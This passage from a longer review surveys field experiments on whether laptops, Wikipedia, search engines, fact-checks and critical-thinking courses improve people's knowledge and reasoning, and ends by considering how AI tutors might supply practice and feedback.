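One Laptop per Child, conceived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and announced in 2005, aimed to give cheap laptops to children in poor regions. Peru bought about 900,000, more than any other country. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2017) reports on a study of 318 rural primary schools there, some of which the government had chosen at random to take part in the programme. After 15 months, the programme had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, and pupils used computers much more at school and at home. Their maths and language scores did not improve. Some evidence suggested that their general cognitive skills had improved, but it was inconclusive.

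Fifteen months may have been too short for teachers to learn how to use the laptops, so *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) followed a different set of 531 schools from the same programme for ten years. Second-graders' test scores still did not improve, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average gain of more than 0.05 SD in maths or 0.03 SD in reading. Pupils in laptop schools were no more likely to finish school or go to university, and slightly fewer of them moved up a grade each year. The government later gave some laptops to the comparison schools, which could have hidden a benefit, but the results were no better for the early years, when those schools had almost no laptops.

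Children became much better at using the laptops, by 0.41 SD. Cueto and colleagues also gave a sample of the children Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning in which the child picks the shape that completes a pattern, and found no significant effect. Few other trials of access have measured reasoning directly.

The laptops came with about 200 e-books, some educational games and parts of Wikipedia, so there was plenty to learn from. But teachers who were trained to use the laptops in lessons did not gain better digital skills. Teachers in laptop schools used computers in class for only 0.8 hours a week more than teachers in other schools, who used them for 3.7 hours. At home, pupils used the laptops more for entertainment. They couldn't go online or install commercial video games, but they could still paint, make music or play Tetris. Many of the children probably couldn't have read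 an encyclopaedia article. In 2016, after years of improvement, only 46% of Peru's second-graders met the national standard in reading, and rural pupils generally did worse.

In Lima, Ofer Malamud, who also worked on the long-run study, and his colleagues gave primary school pupils laptops with internet access at home. Cueto and colleagues report that this had no short-term effect on achievement. Derksen, Michaud-Leclerc and Souza (2022) note in *Restricted Access* that the pupils mostly used the connection for videos, social media and games.

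Connecting schools to the internet may work better. Another study cited by Cueto and colleagues found that test scores in Peruvian primary schools rose by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations one year after the schools got the internet, and by 0.06 to 0.11 after five years. The schools were not connected at random, so this is weaker evidence than the trials. If the finding is right, one explanation is that teachers can choose what children do online in class, while children at home don't have that guidance.

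### Wikipedia in Malawian boarding schools

Derksen and colleagues tried removing the distractions in an experiment at four government boarding schools in Malawi, where pupils had no other internet access during term. They let about 300 randomly chosen secondary pupils use phones that opened only Wikipedia and its companion dictionary, Wiktionary, in a supervised room in the evenings and at weekends. Nobody told them what to read or paid them to read it, and they browsed anonymously.

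The pupils used it for an average of an hour and twenty minutes a week, and each looked at more than 800 pages over the year. They spent about 22% of their time on topics from the school syllabus, with more than twice as long on biology as on any other subject. Most of the remaining time went to general reading. They also looked up world events as they happened without being paid to, which the Beijing students had not done. Derksen and colleagues suggest that young people who have not grown up with censorship may be more curious about world news. The pupils probably also looked up news because they had little else to do online.

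| Exam | All pupils | Pupils below the median at the start |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.10 SD higher | 0.20 SD higher |
| Biology | 0.06 SD higher (could be chance) | 0.14 SD higher |

Pupils above the median made no measurable gains in either subject. The weaker pupils did not spend more time on Wikipedia, so they must have learned more per hour. The stronger pupils may already have read English well enough that another article made little difference. Wikipedia also let weaker pupils look up what they hadn't understood in class, and many articles have a version in simplified English. Most pupils preferred Wikipedia to their biology textbooks and teachers.

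An average gain of 0.10 SD is about a third of the average effect of human tutoring, and it cost about $4 per pupil a month. But the pupils already had to read fairly well. Exams in English and biology also mostly test language and subject knowledge, so they are weak evidence of whether the pupils had become better at judging an argument.

*Access to Online Information is Not Sex Education* (Derksen, Michaud-Leclerc and Nordstrom, 2026) reports that the same pupils did not correct some dangerous mistakes about the risks of HIV and pregnancy. Many Malawians believe, for example, that having unprotected sex once with an infected person is certain to transmit HIV. The true risk is under 1%, and people who think infection is inevitable may stop taking precautions. The researchers asked the pupils about these risks, gave them printed copies of the questions, and asked again several weeks later,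 so the pupils had a chance to look up the correct answers, which were on Wikipedia.

At the end of the school year, fewer than 5% of pupils answered any given HIV question correctly, and access to Wikipedia had made no detectable difference. Five to seven years later, when most had smartphones, at most 15% answered correctly. "Sexual Intercourse" was their most popular Wikipedia page, so they were not avoiding the subject. But most of those who were wrong were certain they were right, so they had no reason to check. Many changed their answers only when the researchers told them the facts directly.

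The pupils, phones and source were the same for both subjects, so they don't explain the contrast with biology. Pupils look up photosynthesis because they know they can't explain it and that an exam is coming, but someone who is sure about HIV doesn't look it up.

### Checking the news with a search engine

Searching online to check a news story, which teachers of media literacy often recommend, can make people more likely to believe a false one. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which people judged whether recently published news stories were true, some after being encouraged to search online. According to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, in an experiment with 3,006 people, those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true,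 and repeated experiments gave similar results. If 30 people in 100 would otherwise have believed a false story, a 19% increase would raise that number to about 36.

The effect was concentrated among people whose search engine returned low-quality sources. Suppose a website invents a story about a new vaccine and several similar sites copy it. Someone who searches for the story that afternoon may find three pages that repeat it and none that deny it, because careful journalists have not yet written about it or never will. Looking for other sources is sensible, but all three pages trace back to the same one.

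Aslett and colleagues randomly chose whom to encourage to search, but they did not randomize the quality of the search results. People who got bad results may have used different search terms or differed in other ways, so it is less certain that better results would have protected them. The researchers also report that searching made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources, while its effect on belief in true stories from mainstream outlets was inconsistent. Searching therefore seems to have made people trust obscure sources more in general, rather than helping them tell true stories from false ones.

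Recent news is especially hard to check by searching. A search about whether antibiotics cure flu returns pages from health agencies, which have had decades to write them. The experiments don't show that searching makes people worse informed about questions like that.

### Mistaking the internet's knowledge for one's own

People who find the right answer online can still misjudge how much they know. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reports nine experiments in which people searched the internet for explanations and then overestimated their own understanding. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, which Keil helped discover, except that here people seem to count what they can look up as something they already know.

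Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, tested whether people who search rate themselves higher simply because they have learned from what they read, in which case the higher rating would be correct. They compared people who searched for explanations with people who read the same explanations without searching. The searchers rated their ability to explain higher, so the act of searching must have added confidence that the reading did not.

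These experiments measured people's confidence but did not show that it damages their reasoning. The most likely harm is that people stop looking for information too soon. The Malawian pupils show how much that can matter, though their misplaced confidence came from what they had heard about HIV, not from a search.

### Four weeks without Facebook

Researchers can also test the effects of access by taking it away. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The researchers then randomly chose some of the users to deactivate and verified that they had.

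People who left Facebook knew less about the news at the end of the month, and their political views were less polarised. They watched more television alone, spent more time with friends and family, and reported being happier. They still used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

Facebook had therefore been both informing its users and polarising them. The two effects can easily have the same cause. If the stories in a user's feed are true but mostly embarrass the other party, he can learn a fact from each one and still end up with a distorted picture, much as the Beijing students became too pessimistic about the stock market. But less polarised views are not necessarily better reasoned, since someone who hears less about politics may be more moderate only because he has less to be angry about.

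### When access helped

Only one of the conditions for success, encouragement, has been properly tested. An experiment in Beijing randomly assigned encouragement to some of the students who had the tool, so the encouragement must have caused the difference between the groups. It was a small payment for reading the news, and many students kept reading after the payments ended.

The case for removing distractions is weaker. Pupils in Malawi learned from a phone with only Wikipedia on it, while pupils in Lima did not learn from an unrestricted connection, but the two groups also differed in age, country and schooling. Removing distractions can't be essential, because the encouraged students in Beijing read the news even though they also had access to YouTube. It isn't sufficient either, because rural Peruvian children did no better in maths or reading after getting laptops without internet access.

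The search experiments suggest that good sources matter most when someone is already looking for information. Access to good sources didn't change the Malawian pupils' beliefs about HIV, because the pupils felt no need to look. An exam gave those pupils a reason to read about biology, and $2.50 gave the Beijing students a reason to open a newspaper they had thought wasn't worth the trouble. Most adults have no upcoming exam and no researcher paying them, and low voluntary use is also a problem for AI learning platforms.

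## Experiments that gave people facts

Many people don look up facts that are available to them, but researchers can avoid this problem by showing participants the correct fact on a screen. If someone is still wrong after that, the reason can't be the effort of finding the fact or a lack of interest in looking for it. In most of these experiments, people accept the fact, even when they would rather it weren't true. But their other opinions change much less, and the effect of the correction often fades within weeks.

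### The backfire effect

For several years, many people believed that corrections could do harm. In *When Corrections Fail*, the political scientists Nyhan and Reifler (2010) reported that correcting a false belief could strengthen it, which they called a backfire effect.

In autumn 2005, 130 students read a mock news article in which President Bush defended the Iraq war by warning that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. For some students, the article then described an official American report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction when the US invaded. All the students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had had such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before the troops arrived. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed, compared with 32% of those who did not. Among the other students, the figures were 13% and 22%.

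Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who read something unwelcome think up arguments against it and can end up with more reasons for their view than before. But the experiment included only 33 conservatives. If four or five of those who read the correction had answered differently, the effect would have disappeared. The next spring, Nyhan and Reifler ran a new version with a simpler article, and this time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. The Bush administration had by then distanced itself from weapons as the reason for the war, which may have made the correction easier to accept.

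Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the effect on a much larger scale. They tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, choosing divisive issues on which a backfire seemed most likely, and found no backfire. People generally moved towards the facts, though their politics often affected how far.

Nyhan has since accepted that backfire effects are extremely rare. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021), he points out that he and Reifler saw the effect in only two of their five experiments, and that journalists and other researchers made it sound far more general.

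*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* tested whether corrections could also backfire by introducing myths to people who had never heard them. People who had seen neither the false claims nor the corrections rated their belief in the claims at 4.29 on average. People who had seen only the corrections rated it at 2.37 immediately afterwards and 3.99 after a delay. So the corrections did not spread the myths, but most of their benefit soon disappeared.

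Reviews that pool many experiments also find that corrections usually help. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that corrections reduce false beliefs but don't eliminate them, and that they work best when they explain in detail why a claim is wrong. Nyhan adds that the effects are smaller for real political issues, and that published averages may be too high because studies that find an effect are easier to publish.

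### Accepting a fact-check and keeping the candidate

Nyhan and Reifler later joined Wood and Porter to test fact-checks during the 2016 American presidential campaign, when people had strong reasons to defend their own side. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues) reports two experiments. In the first, 1,203 people from a polling company's panel and 2,983 from an online marketplace for small paid tasks each read one of several articles. Some read about Donald Trump's convention speech, in which he described rising crime. For some of these readers, the article also included official statistics showing that violent crime had fallen dramatically and that the murder rate in 2015 was half that of 1991.

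Participants then rated how crime had changed on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers meant a larger increase. In the polling sample, Trump supporters who had read only his claims averaged 4.17, and those who also read the fact-check averaged 3.31. Supporters who read both and then a response from Trump's campaign chairman dismissing the figures averaged 3.62, so most of the correction remained.

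The fact-check did not change opinions of Trump. His supporters became more suspicious of the source, and their average rating of the accuracy of federal crime statistics fell from 3.0 to 2.7 out of 4. It would be odd for people to change their minds about crime because of a figure while losing trust in those who produced it, so some participants may have just repeated a number they had read a minute earlier.

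In the second experiment, Nyhan and colleagues asked 1,546 people to watch the first presidential debate. Afterwards, participants read Trump's statement that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio, and half of them also read that unemployment had fallen in both states. Reading this made supporters of both candidates more accurate about unemployment. Five days later, Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to think he had won the debate, but they liked him as much as before and were just as likely to vote for him.

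This may be reasonable. Someone who supports a candidate because of his tax policy has little reason to switch when she learns that he was wrong about crime. She may also have assumed all along that politicians exaggerate. But if most voters respond like this, a candidate loses very little support by getting the facts wrong.

### Le Pen's claims about refugees

A false claim may win votes even after a fact-check corrects it. For *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics* (2020), Barrera, Guriev and colleagues surveyed 2,480 voters in five French regions where the far right was strong, in March 2017, a month before the presidential election. Two of these economists also worked on the study of mobile internet and trust in government.

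They randomly divided the voters into four groups. One group read statements by the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen. For example, she had said that 99% of the refugees in pictures she had seen were men, so they must have come for money and not for safety. Another group read only official figures, which showed that 58% of the migrants crossing the Mediterranean in 2015 were men. A third read her statements followed by the figures, and the fourth read nothing. The table compares the first three groups with the fourth.

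| What people read | Knowledge of the figures | Share who thought refugees came for economic reasons | Share intending to vote for Le Pen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Pen's statements | Less accurate | 13 points higher | 5 points higher |
| Her statements, then official figures | More accurate | 7 points higher | 5 points higher |
| Official figures only | More accurate | No clear change | 3 points higher (could be chance) |

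People learned the figures from the fact-check, and it roughly halved Le Pen's influence on their views of refugees' motives. But it didn't reduce the number who planned to vote for her. Distrust of official sources can't explain this, because people believed the official figures much more than hers.

Barrera and colleagues think the main reason is that reading anything about immigration made the subject seem more important, which helped the candidate best known for opposing it. Some evidence for this comes from people who initially overestimated unemployment among immigrants. Reading only the official figures raised their support for Le Pen by 5 points, even though the figures were better news than they expected.

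The effects on voting are less certain than the effects on knowledge. They were statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how people had voted before, and how people say they will vote a few minutes after reading something is a poor guide to how they vote a month later. It is safer to conclude that correcting the figures improved people's knowledge much more than it changed their political choices.

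### How corrections fade

Most experiments measure beliefs within minutes. In *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*, Carey, Chun and colleagues (2024) measured them again about six weeks later. They studied beliefs about the 2022 election for governor of Arizona, which the Republican Kari Lake narrowly lost. Faulty ballot printing had caused problems at polling places in both conservative and other areas of Maricopa County, but Lake and her allies claimed that it was a plot to suppress votes in conservative areas.

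In December 2022, 2,896 Americans read either a fact-check explaining this or an article about birdwatching. The fact-check lowered belief that only conservative areas had been affected by 0.27 points on a four-point scale. By late January, the effect had shrunk by about 60%, to 0.11 points. The fact-check also slightly reduced belief that Katie Hobbs had won because of fraud, but the researchers could no longer detect that effect in January.

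The wording of a correction can affect how well it lasts. In the experiments reported in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, belief in false headlines gradually rose again after every kind of correction, but stayed lower than among people who had seen no correction. Corrections that stated both the false detail and the true one, and labelled each, lasted best. This makes sense because someone who remembers only that a story was wrong still doesn't know what is true.

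Outside an experiment, people also keep hearing the false claim. In April 2011, President Obama released his full birth certificate to disprove the rumour that he was born abroad. More Americans then accepted that he was born in the US, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level. Nyhan attributes such reversals partly to politicians and media outlets that keep repeating a myth long after people have read one correction.

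Corrections also miss many of the people who need them. Nyhan cites a study of web browsing before the 2016 election in which only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy site also read the fact-check. But poor reach may not explain every persistent myth. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues studied the belief that fraud was widespread in the 2020 election and found that very few Americans got a heavily one-sided selection of news online. Even Trump supporters changed their views about fraud claims when the researchers showed them fact-checks, yet the myth has lasted for years.

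### Why the next claim gets no more scrutiny

Carey and colleagues also asked about elections in general. People who read the Arizona fact-check were no more confident than the others that officials had counted votes accurately across the country in 2022 or 2020. They also thought fraud had decided as many seats in Congress as the others did. This may be partly because more than half of the participants were already at the top of the confidence scale. But the researchers found no sign that people who started with less confidence responded differently.

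Carey and colleagues note that fact-checks about COVID-19 had similarly narrow effects. They reduced belief in the claims they addressed but did not make people more willing to get vaccinated.

One reason is that a single correction is weak evidence about a general belief. Suppose a man has heard 20 stories of election fraud and believes all of them. He accepts a fact-check that disproves one, but he still believes the other 19, so he understandably still thinks fraud is common. He ought to wonder whether he was too quick to believe the rest, but nothing in the fact-check prompts him to.

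The Arizona myth also rests on a mistake that people could easily make again. Printing problems in conservative areas suggest a plot only if other areas had fewer of them. The fact-check supplied that comparison, as an AI could. But a reader who accepts the fact-check has not necessarily learned to look for such comparisons himself. If he hears next year that voting machines failed in conservative areas of another state, he may believe in a plot just as readily. Spotting the same mistake in the new story would require transfer.

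People may not even use the correction when they reason about the same story. Suppose a woman reads that a minister took a bribe and later learns that he didn't. She says no when asked whether he took it, but she may still suspect corruption when asked why he approved an unpopular contract. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Would I lie to you?* reports that it is often stronger when researchers ask people to draw conclusions than when they ask directly about the false claim.

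Fact-checks sometimes change how people judge other claims, but not always for the better. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* describes experiments with fact-checks and other measures against misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of these measures made people less likely to believe both false claims and true ones. Someone who becomes suspicious of everything will reject more falsehoods without getting better at telling them from the truth.

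General opinions can change when the new fact covers more than one case. Carey and colleagues cite research in which Americans overestimated how many of the other party's voters supported undemocratic practices such as political violence. Learning the true figures made them less hostile towards those voters. They had good reason to change their minds, because a survey of a whole party is much better evidence about its members than one disproved story is about elections.

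### Facts that people could use

Economists run similar experiments, but usually to learn whether a fact changes what people do. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) reviews many of them, on subjects from tax evasion to house prices.

One of the clearest successes came from testing wells for arsenic, which occurs naturally in some groundwater and which people can't taste. Malgosia Madajewicz and her colleagues found that when households learned their wells were unsafe, many switched to safe ones. Rational ignorance would predict this, because a family that changes wells gets the whole benefit, whereas a voter who learns the true crime rate can do almost nothing with it. The test also gave families information that would have been difficult to get for themselves.

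But a useful fact isn't always enough. Haaland and colleagues cite a study by Michael Kremer and Edward Miguel in which information on how to avoid worm infections had little effect. They note that most such studies in developing countries measure what people do, not what they believe. So when information fails, it is often unclear whether people didn't believe it or believed it but didn't act on it.

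Averages can also hide real changes. Suppose researchers tell people how their income compares with everyone else's. Half learn they are poorer than they thought and now want higher taxes on the rich, while the other half learn they are richer than they thought and now want lower ones. Average support for the taxes stays the same even though everyone has responded to the information. Haaland and colleagues therefore recommend asking people what they believe before giving them the information.

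Barrera and colleagues describe an experiment by Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews in which readily available information corrected partisan bias, but some people chose to go without the information when it cost as little as fifty cents. An AI assistant that gave people the relevant fact without being asked would spare them this choice, if they were already using it.

The well test also shows that a fact can keep helping people after they forget it. A family that has switched to a safe well will keep drinking clean water even if nobody remembers the test result, while a voter who forgets a fact-check no longer benefits from it. But if the family moves to another village, someone will need to test the well there too.

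## Trials and studies of teaching people to reason

Someone who could judge evidence well would not need a fact-check for every new claim, but it is less clear what would teach this skill. In the 1960s, some psychologists argued that learning to read and write was enough to make people think more abstractly. But their evidence came from comparing children who went to school with children who didn't, so they could not tell whether literacy or something else about school had made the difference.

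### Literacy without school in Liberia

In *Literacy without Schooling*, Scribner and Cole (1978) separated literacy from schooling by studying the Vai of Liberia, who had invented a script for their own language about 150 years earlier. Between 20% and 25% of Vai men could read and write the script, which they learned from each other, without schools or professional teachers. They used it mostly for letters, but also for business accounts and lists of gifts at funerals.

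Scribner and Cole gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 Vai adults. People with more years of school did better at sorting things into groups and solving verbal reasoning problems, but people who could read only the Vai script did no better than people who could not read at all.

The researchers then designed tasks that resembled what Vai readers actually did. A letter has to make sense to someone who isn't there, so they taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to a listener who had never seen it. Men who knew the script gave much better explanations, whether they spoke face to face or dictated a letter. They usually began by saying what kind of game it was, much as Vai letters begin by telling the reader what to expect.

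The script also has no spaces between words and doesn't mark tone, so readers say strings of syllables aloud until they recognise a word. Experienced readers understood recorded sentences broken into syllables better than everyone else did. When the recording paused between words instead, knowing the script made no difference.

Literacy improved the skills that people practised and a few closely related ones, while schooling was associated with better performance on a wider range of problems. Scribner and Cole suggest this is because schools give pupils a lot of practice in treating each problem as an example of a general type. But Vai adults were not assigned to school at random, so those who went may have differed from the start. The sorting and reasoning tasks also resemble schoolwork, so former pupils may have had an advantage that would not help them judge a rumour.

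Not everyone accepts the broader conclusions drawn from the Vai research. *Does reading make you smarter?* argues that the most extreme interpretations of Scribner and Cole's later book spread without any new data and discouraged further research. The Vai used their script for only a few purposes, and someone who reads books full of arguments may get more from literacy than someone who reads letters about money.

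### What a year of school does to IQ scores

The evidence that school itself improves performance on tests of thinking is much stronger. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. That would move someone at the 50th percentile to somewhere between about the 53rd and the 63rd.

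People who do well on IQ tests tend to stay in school longer, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used only studies that tried to separate the effect of schooling from this tendency. Some took account of people's scores from before their schooling diverged. Others used changes in the law that forced pupils to stay in school longer, or compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school. Children born a week apart on either side of the cutoff should be equally clever on average, but the older ones may have had an extra year of lessons.

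The gains appeared in every broad type of mental ability the studies measured and lasted across people's lives. This makes it hard to argue that general thinking skills can't be taught, and supports the view that schooling contributed to the twentieth-century rise in IQ scores.

But a year of school takes hundreds of hours, and most adults have already left. A higher IQ score also doesn't show that someone has learned to ask what would have happened to a patient without the pills. If a short course on judging evidence worked, it would take much less time.

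### Lessons on judging treatment claims

Informed Health Choices, a project run mainly by researchers in East Africa and Norway, has produced some of the best evidence on such courses. It teaches people to judge claims about treatments, such as the claim that a herbal tea cures colds. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) reports on a trial in 120 Ugandan primary schools. Half of the schools, chosen at random, gave their 10- to 12-year-olds nine 80-minute lessons over one term, after the teachers had attended a two-day workshop.

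The second lesson, for example, is about the mistake of relying on someone's experience of using a treatment. This is the mistake of the patient who thinks last winter's antibiotics cured her flu because she got better. The class reads a chapter of a comic in which two children, John and Julie, learn about this mistake. The teacher asks questions about the story and gives more examples, and the children do an activity together and then written exercises. Later lessons explain why a fair test needs similar groups and enough people.

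The children then took a multiple-choice test with two questions on each of the 12 ideas in the lessons. They needed 13 correct answers out of 24 to pass, and someone guessing would get about nine. At the end of term, 69% of the children who had the lessons passed, compared with 27% of the others. A year later, the figures were 80% and 52%.

The researchers couldn't explain why the comparison group improved so much. Also, 38% of children in the schools that had taught the lessons and 55% in the others missed the second test. The lessons appeared to add about 17 percentage points to average scores after a year. Under the most pessimistic assumption about who was missing, they added about 6, so they almost certainly helped, but by an uncertain amount.

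The lessons raised average scores by nearly one standard deviation, about three times the average effect of human tutoring on school subjects. However, the comparison favors the lessons because the test covered exactly what they taught. Children who read well gained about twice as much as those without basic reading skills, so such lessons may not help the least educated most.

The same project made a podcast for parents, covering nine ideas. Each main episode told a short story about a treatment claim, explained how to judge it and gave another example. Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues (2020) tested the podcast in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast*. Research assistants visited parents every week and played them two episodes to make sure they heard it. A comparison group heard ordinary public health announcements. The test used examples that were not in the podcast.

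The project later developed ten shorter lessons for secondary schools. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combined trials in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, covering 244 schools and 11,344 students. Teachers used lesson plans on a phone or computer and could teach with only a blackboard.

| Who was taught | Teaching | Passed soon afterwards | Passed a year later |
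|---|---|---|---|
| Ugandan primary pupils | Nine 80-minute lessons | 69%, against 27% of the comparison group | 80%, against 52% |
| Ugandan parents | 13 podcast episodes over 7 to 10 weeks | 71%, against 38% | 47%, against 40% |
| Secondary students in three countries | Ten 40-minute lessons | 58%, against 26% | 53%, against 29% |

The tests and pass marks differed between rows, so comparing groups within a row is safer than comparing rows. Still, the parents forgot much more than the children did. Semakula and colleagues suggest that parents needed more active practice. This is plausible, since the parents mostly listened, whereas the children answered questions and did exercises, but the parents were also older and had no teacher. A trial could test the suggestion by adding exercises to the podcast for some parents.

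The secondary-school results show that under seven hours of lessons can have a lasting effect, but many students learned little. Nearly half failed after a year, and only 16% got at least 14 of the 18 questions right, compared with 2% in the other schools. In Kenya, the pass rate among students who had the lessons fell from 62% to 53% over the year. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* (Chesire, Kaseje and colleagues, 2025) concludes that students probably need follow-up training.

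### Using the lessons outside class

A student who passes a test may still not remember to question a claim when a relative makes it at home. To study this, Chesire and colleagues asked ten randomly chosen students from each secondary school to write down a health claim they had come across in the past week. Among those who correctly identified what the claim was based on, 62% of the students who had taken the lessons judged its reliability correctly, compared with 42% of those who hadn't. This is encouraging because the students brought their own claims. But the comparison leaves out everyone who couldn't identify the basis of the claim, so the two groups may no longer have been alike.

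The students' decisions changed less than their judgments did. The researchers found no substantial difference in the reasons students gave for following or rejecting the health advice. In the primary-school trial, children who had the lessons were only slightly more likely to say they had thought about what the last claim they heard was based on, and that difference could be due to chance.

The lessons also had some drawbacks. About 18% of the secondary students found them stressful. Around half of the teachers said they had seen students relying, at least sometimes, on the false claims that the lessons used as examples. That figure has no comparison group, and students may have already believed these claims. Still, a teacher who uses a false claim as an example should make sure the class remembers what was wrong with it.

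### Two programmes against misinformation in India

A programme in Bihar, India's poorest state, had good results with even less classroom time. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial, run with a state agency, that offered classes to teenagers in 583 villages. In about half of the villages, chosen at random, students took four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks on biased thinking, checking sources and deciding what to share. The other students took four classes in conversational English, so any difference between the groups was unlikely to come merely from attending a course, although the two courses also had different teachers.

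The classes used health claims as examples and included homework. In the last class, one student played a parent who repeats a false claim over dinner, and another played the child who has to respond. This was useful practice because children there are expected to defer to their elders.

Afterwards, the students judged eight news stories, four true and four false. The classes had covered only two of them. Students who had taken the course were better at telling true from false by 0.32 standard deviations, and the result held when the researchers left out the two familiar stories. At first, the students also became slightly more doubtful about true stories, but this effect had disappeared four months later.

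At the four-month follow-up, the researchers also asked about political news, which the course had not covered. Students who had taken the course were better at judging these stories by 0.31 standard deviations. Their parents, who had not taken the classes, had also become better at telling true stories from false ones.

However, the students were still judging short statements that somebody else had chosen. A student could do well by learning to distrust sensational stories, which is useful but falls short of being able to evaluate an argument. The course also had no overall effect on students' willingness to take on a volunteer role correcting false claims, although boys became more willing.

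An earlier programme in India lasted only an hour. Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* tested this in-person training in a study of 1,224 people during the 2019 elections. According to Amar and colleagues, the training covered two tools for checking information and had no overall effect.

The two courses differed in more than length, so their results don't show that six hours works and one hour doesn't. The shorter course taught adults during an election and tested them on political claims that many had reasons to believe. The teenagers in Bihar took a government-backed course that ended with a certificate. Amar and colleagues think that repetition, official support and lessons suited to local conditions all mattered, but their trial cannot separate the effects of these. The course also needed regular reminders to keep attendance up, and students still attended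 only about three of the four classes on average.

### How far reasoning skills transfer

In 1901, the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued that learning one task helps with another only when the two share elements. Their opponents thought education strengthened the mind in general, as exercise strengthens the body. Researchers still disagree about how far skills transfer, although few would now defend either extreme.

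Some of the best evidence for transfer comes from the psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues. In the 1980s, they taught people the law of large numbers, the rule that large samples are more reliable than small ones, and then gave them problems that did not look like statistics. For example, they asked why a traveller who has a superb first meal at a restaurant is often disappointed when she goes back.

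When asked why a diner who had a superb first meal at a restaurant was disappointed when she went back, many people suggest that the chef has left or that she expected too much. But few restaurants serve superb food every time, so a single superb meal is probably partly luck, and the next meal is likely to be closer to the restaurant's average. Less than half an hour of training made people more likely to give this kind of statistical answer. The training worked best when the researchers both explained the statistical rule and showed how to apply it to everyday examples.

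Nisbett and Geoffrey Fong later taught people using examples from either sport or ability testing, then tested them on both. Immediately afterwards, people did equally well on both subjects. Two weeks later, they did better on the subject they had studied, but still outperformed untrained people on the other.

Logic lessons seem to transfer less well. Patricia Cheng, Nisbett and their colleagues found that a university course in logic barely improved students' performance on the Wason selection task, a four-card puzzle. Nisbett argued that training in statistics can build on a rough sense of statistical rules that people already have. A football fan knows, for example, that one lucky win doesn't make a team the best in the league. People have no comparable everyday version of the rule in the card puzzle.

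In 2015, Philip Abrami and his colleagues reviewed a much wider range of courses. They found that teaching critical thinking raised scores on general critical-thinking tests by an average of about 0.30 standard deviations, close to the average effect of human tutoring. Courses seemed to work better when they included discussion, realistic problems and mentoring. In an earlier review, they found that teaching critical thinking explicitly worked much better than expecting students to pick it up while studying something else. Many of the studies didn't assign students at random, so these comparisons are less reliable than the trials in Uganda and India.

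Sceptics reply that students may do well on a test that tells them to think critically and still fail to do it anywhere else. An experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak supports this view. They asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when a ray strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some people had just read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army and sending small groups along different roads. Most of them still didn't see that the same idea would work on the tumour until the researchers hinted that the story might help.

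The cognitive scientist Daniel Willingham argues that people need to know about a subject to think critically about it. Someone may understand that a fair comparison needs similar groups, but if he knows nothing about farming, he won't realise that two fields with different soil make a bad test of a fertiliser.

The sceptics are probably right that no short course will make people reason better about everything. But the public would benefit a lot from even modest transfer, such as using a lesson about one health claim to judge another. The Ugandan primary-school trial found some sign of slightly broader transfer. Nsangi and colleagues included two questions on an idea the lessons hadn't covered, the difference between association and cause, which Judith missed with the skin cream. A year later, 36% of the children who had the lessons got both questions right, compared with 27% of the others.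 For the lesson on personal experience, the figures were 52% and 27%, so the benefit for the untaught idea was about a third as large as for this taught one.

### What AI could supply

The successful courses had repeated sessions, a teacher, and chances to practise and get feedback. No trial tested these features separately, so it is unclear which were essential. AI could supply some of them more easily than others.

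Practice is probably the easiest thing for an AI to provide. A textbook has a fixed set of examples, but an AI could keep producing new ones about medicines, fertilisers or election claims, which might help people recognise the same mistake in different subjects. It could also give feedback on a student's explanation, which a teacher with 50 students rarely has time to do. If a student rejects a study because it was "too small" when the real problem was unfair groups, the AI could point this out. The feedback would have to be correct, and the AI would have to wait for the student to try first.

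An AI can offer as many sessions as anyone wants, but it can't make people come back. The Bihar programme relied on reminders and a certificate to keep people attending. According to *Process Evaluation of Teaching Critical Thinking About Health*, teacher training and support from education officials helped schools in Kenya deliver their lessons. An AI could do some of a teacher's explaining and questioning, but a school would still have to schedule the lessons.

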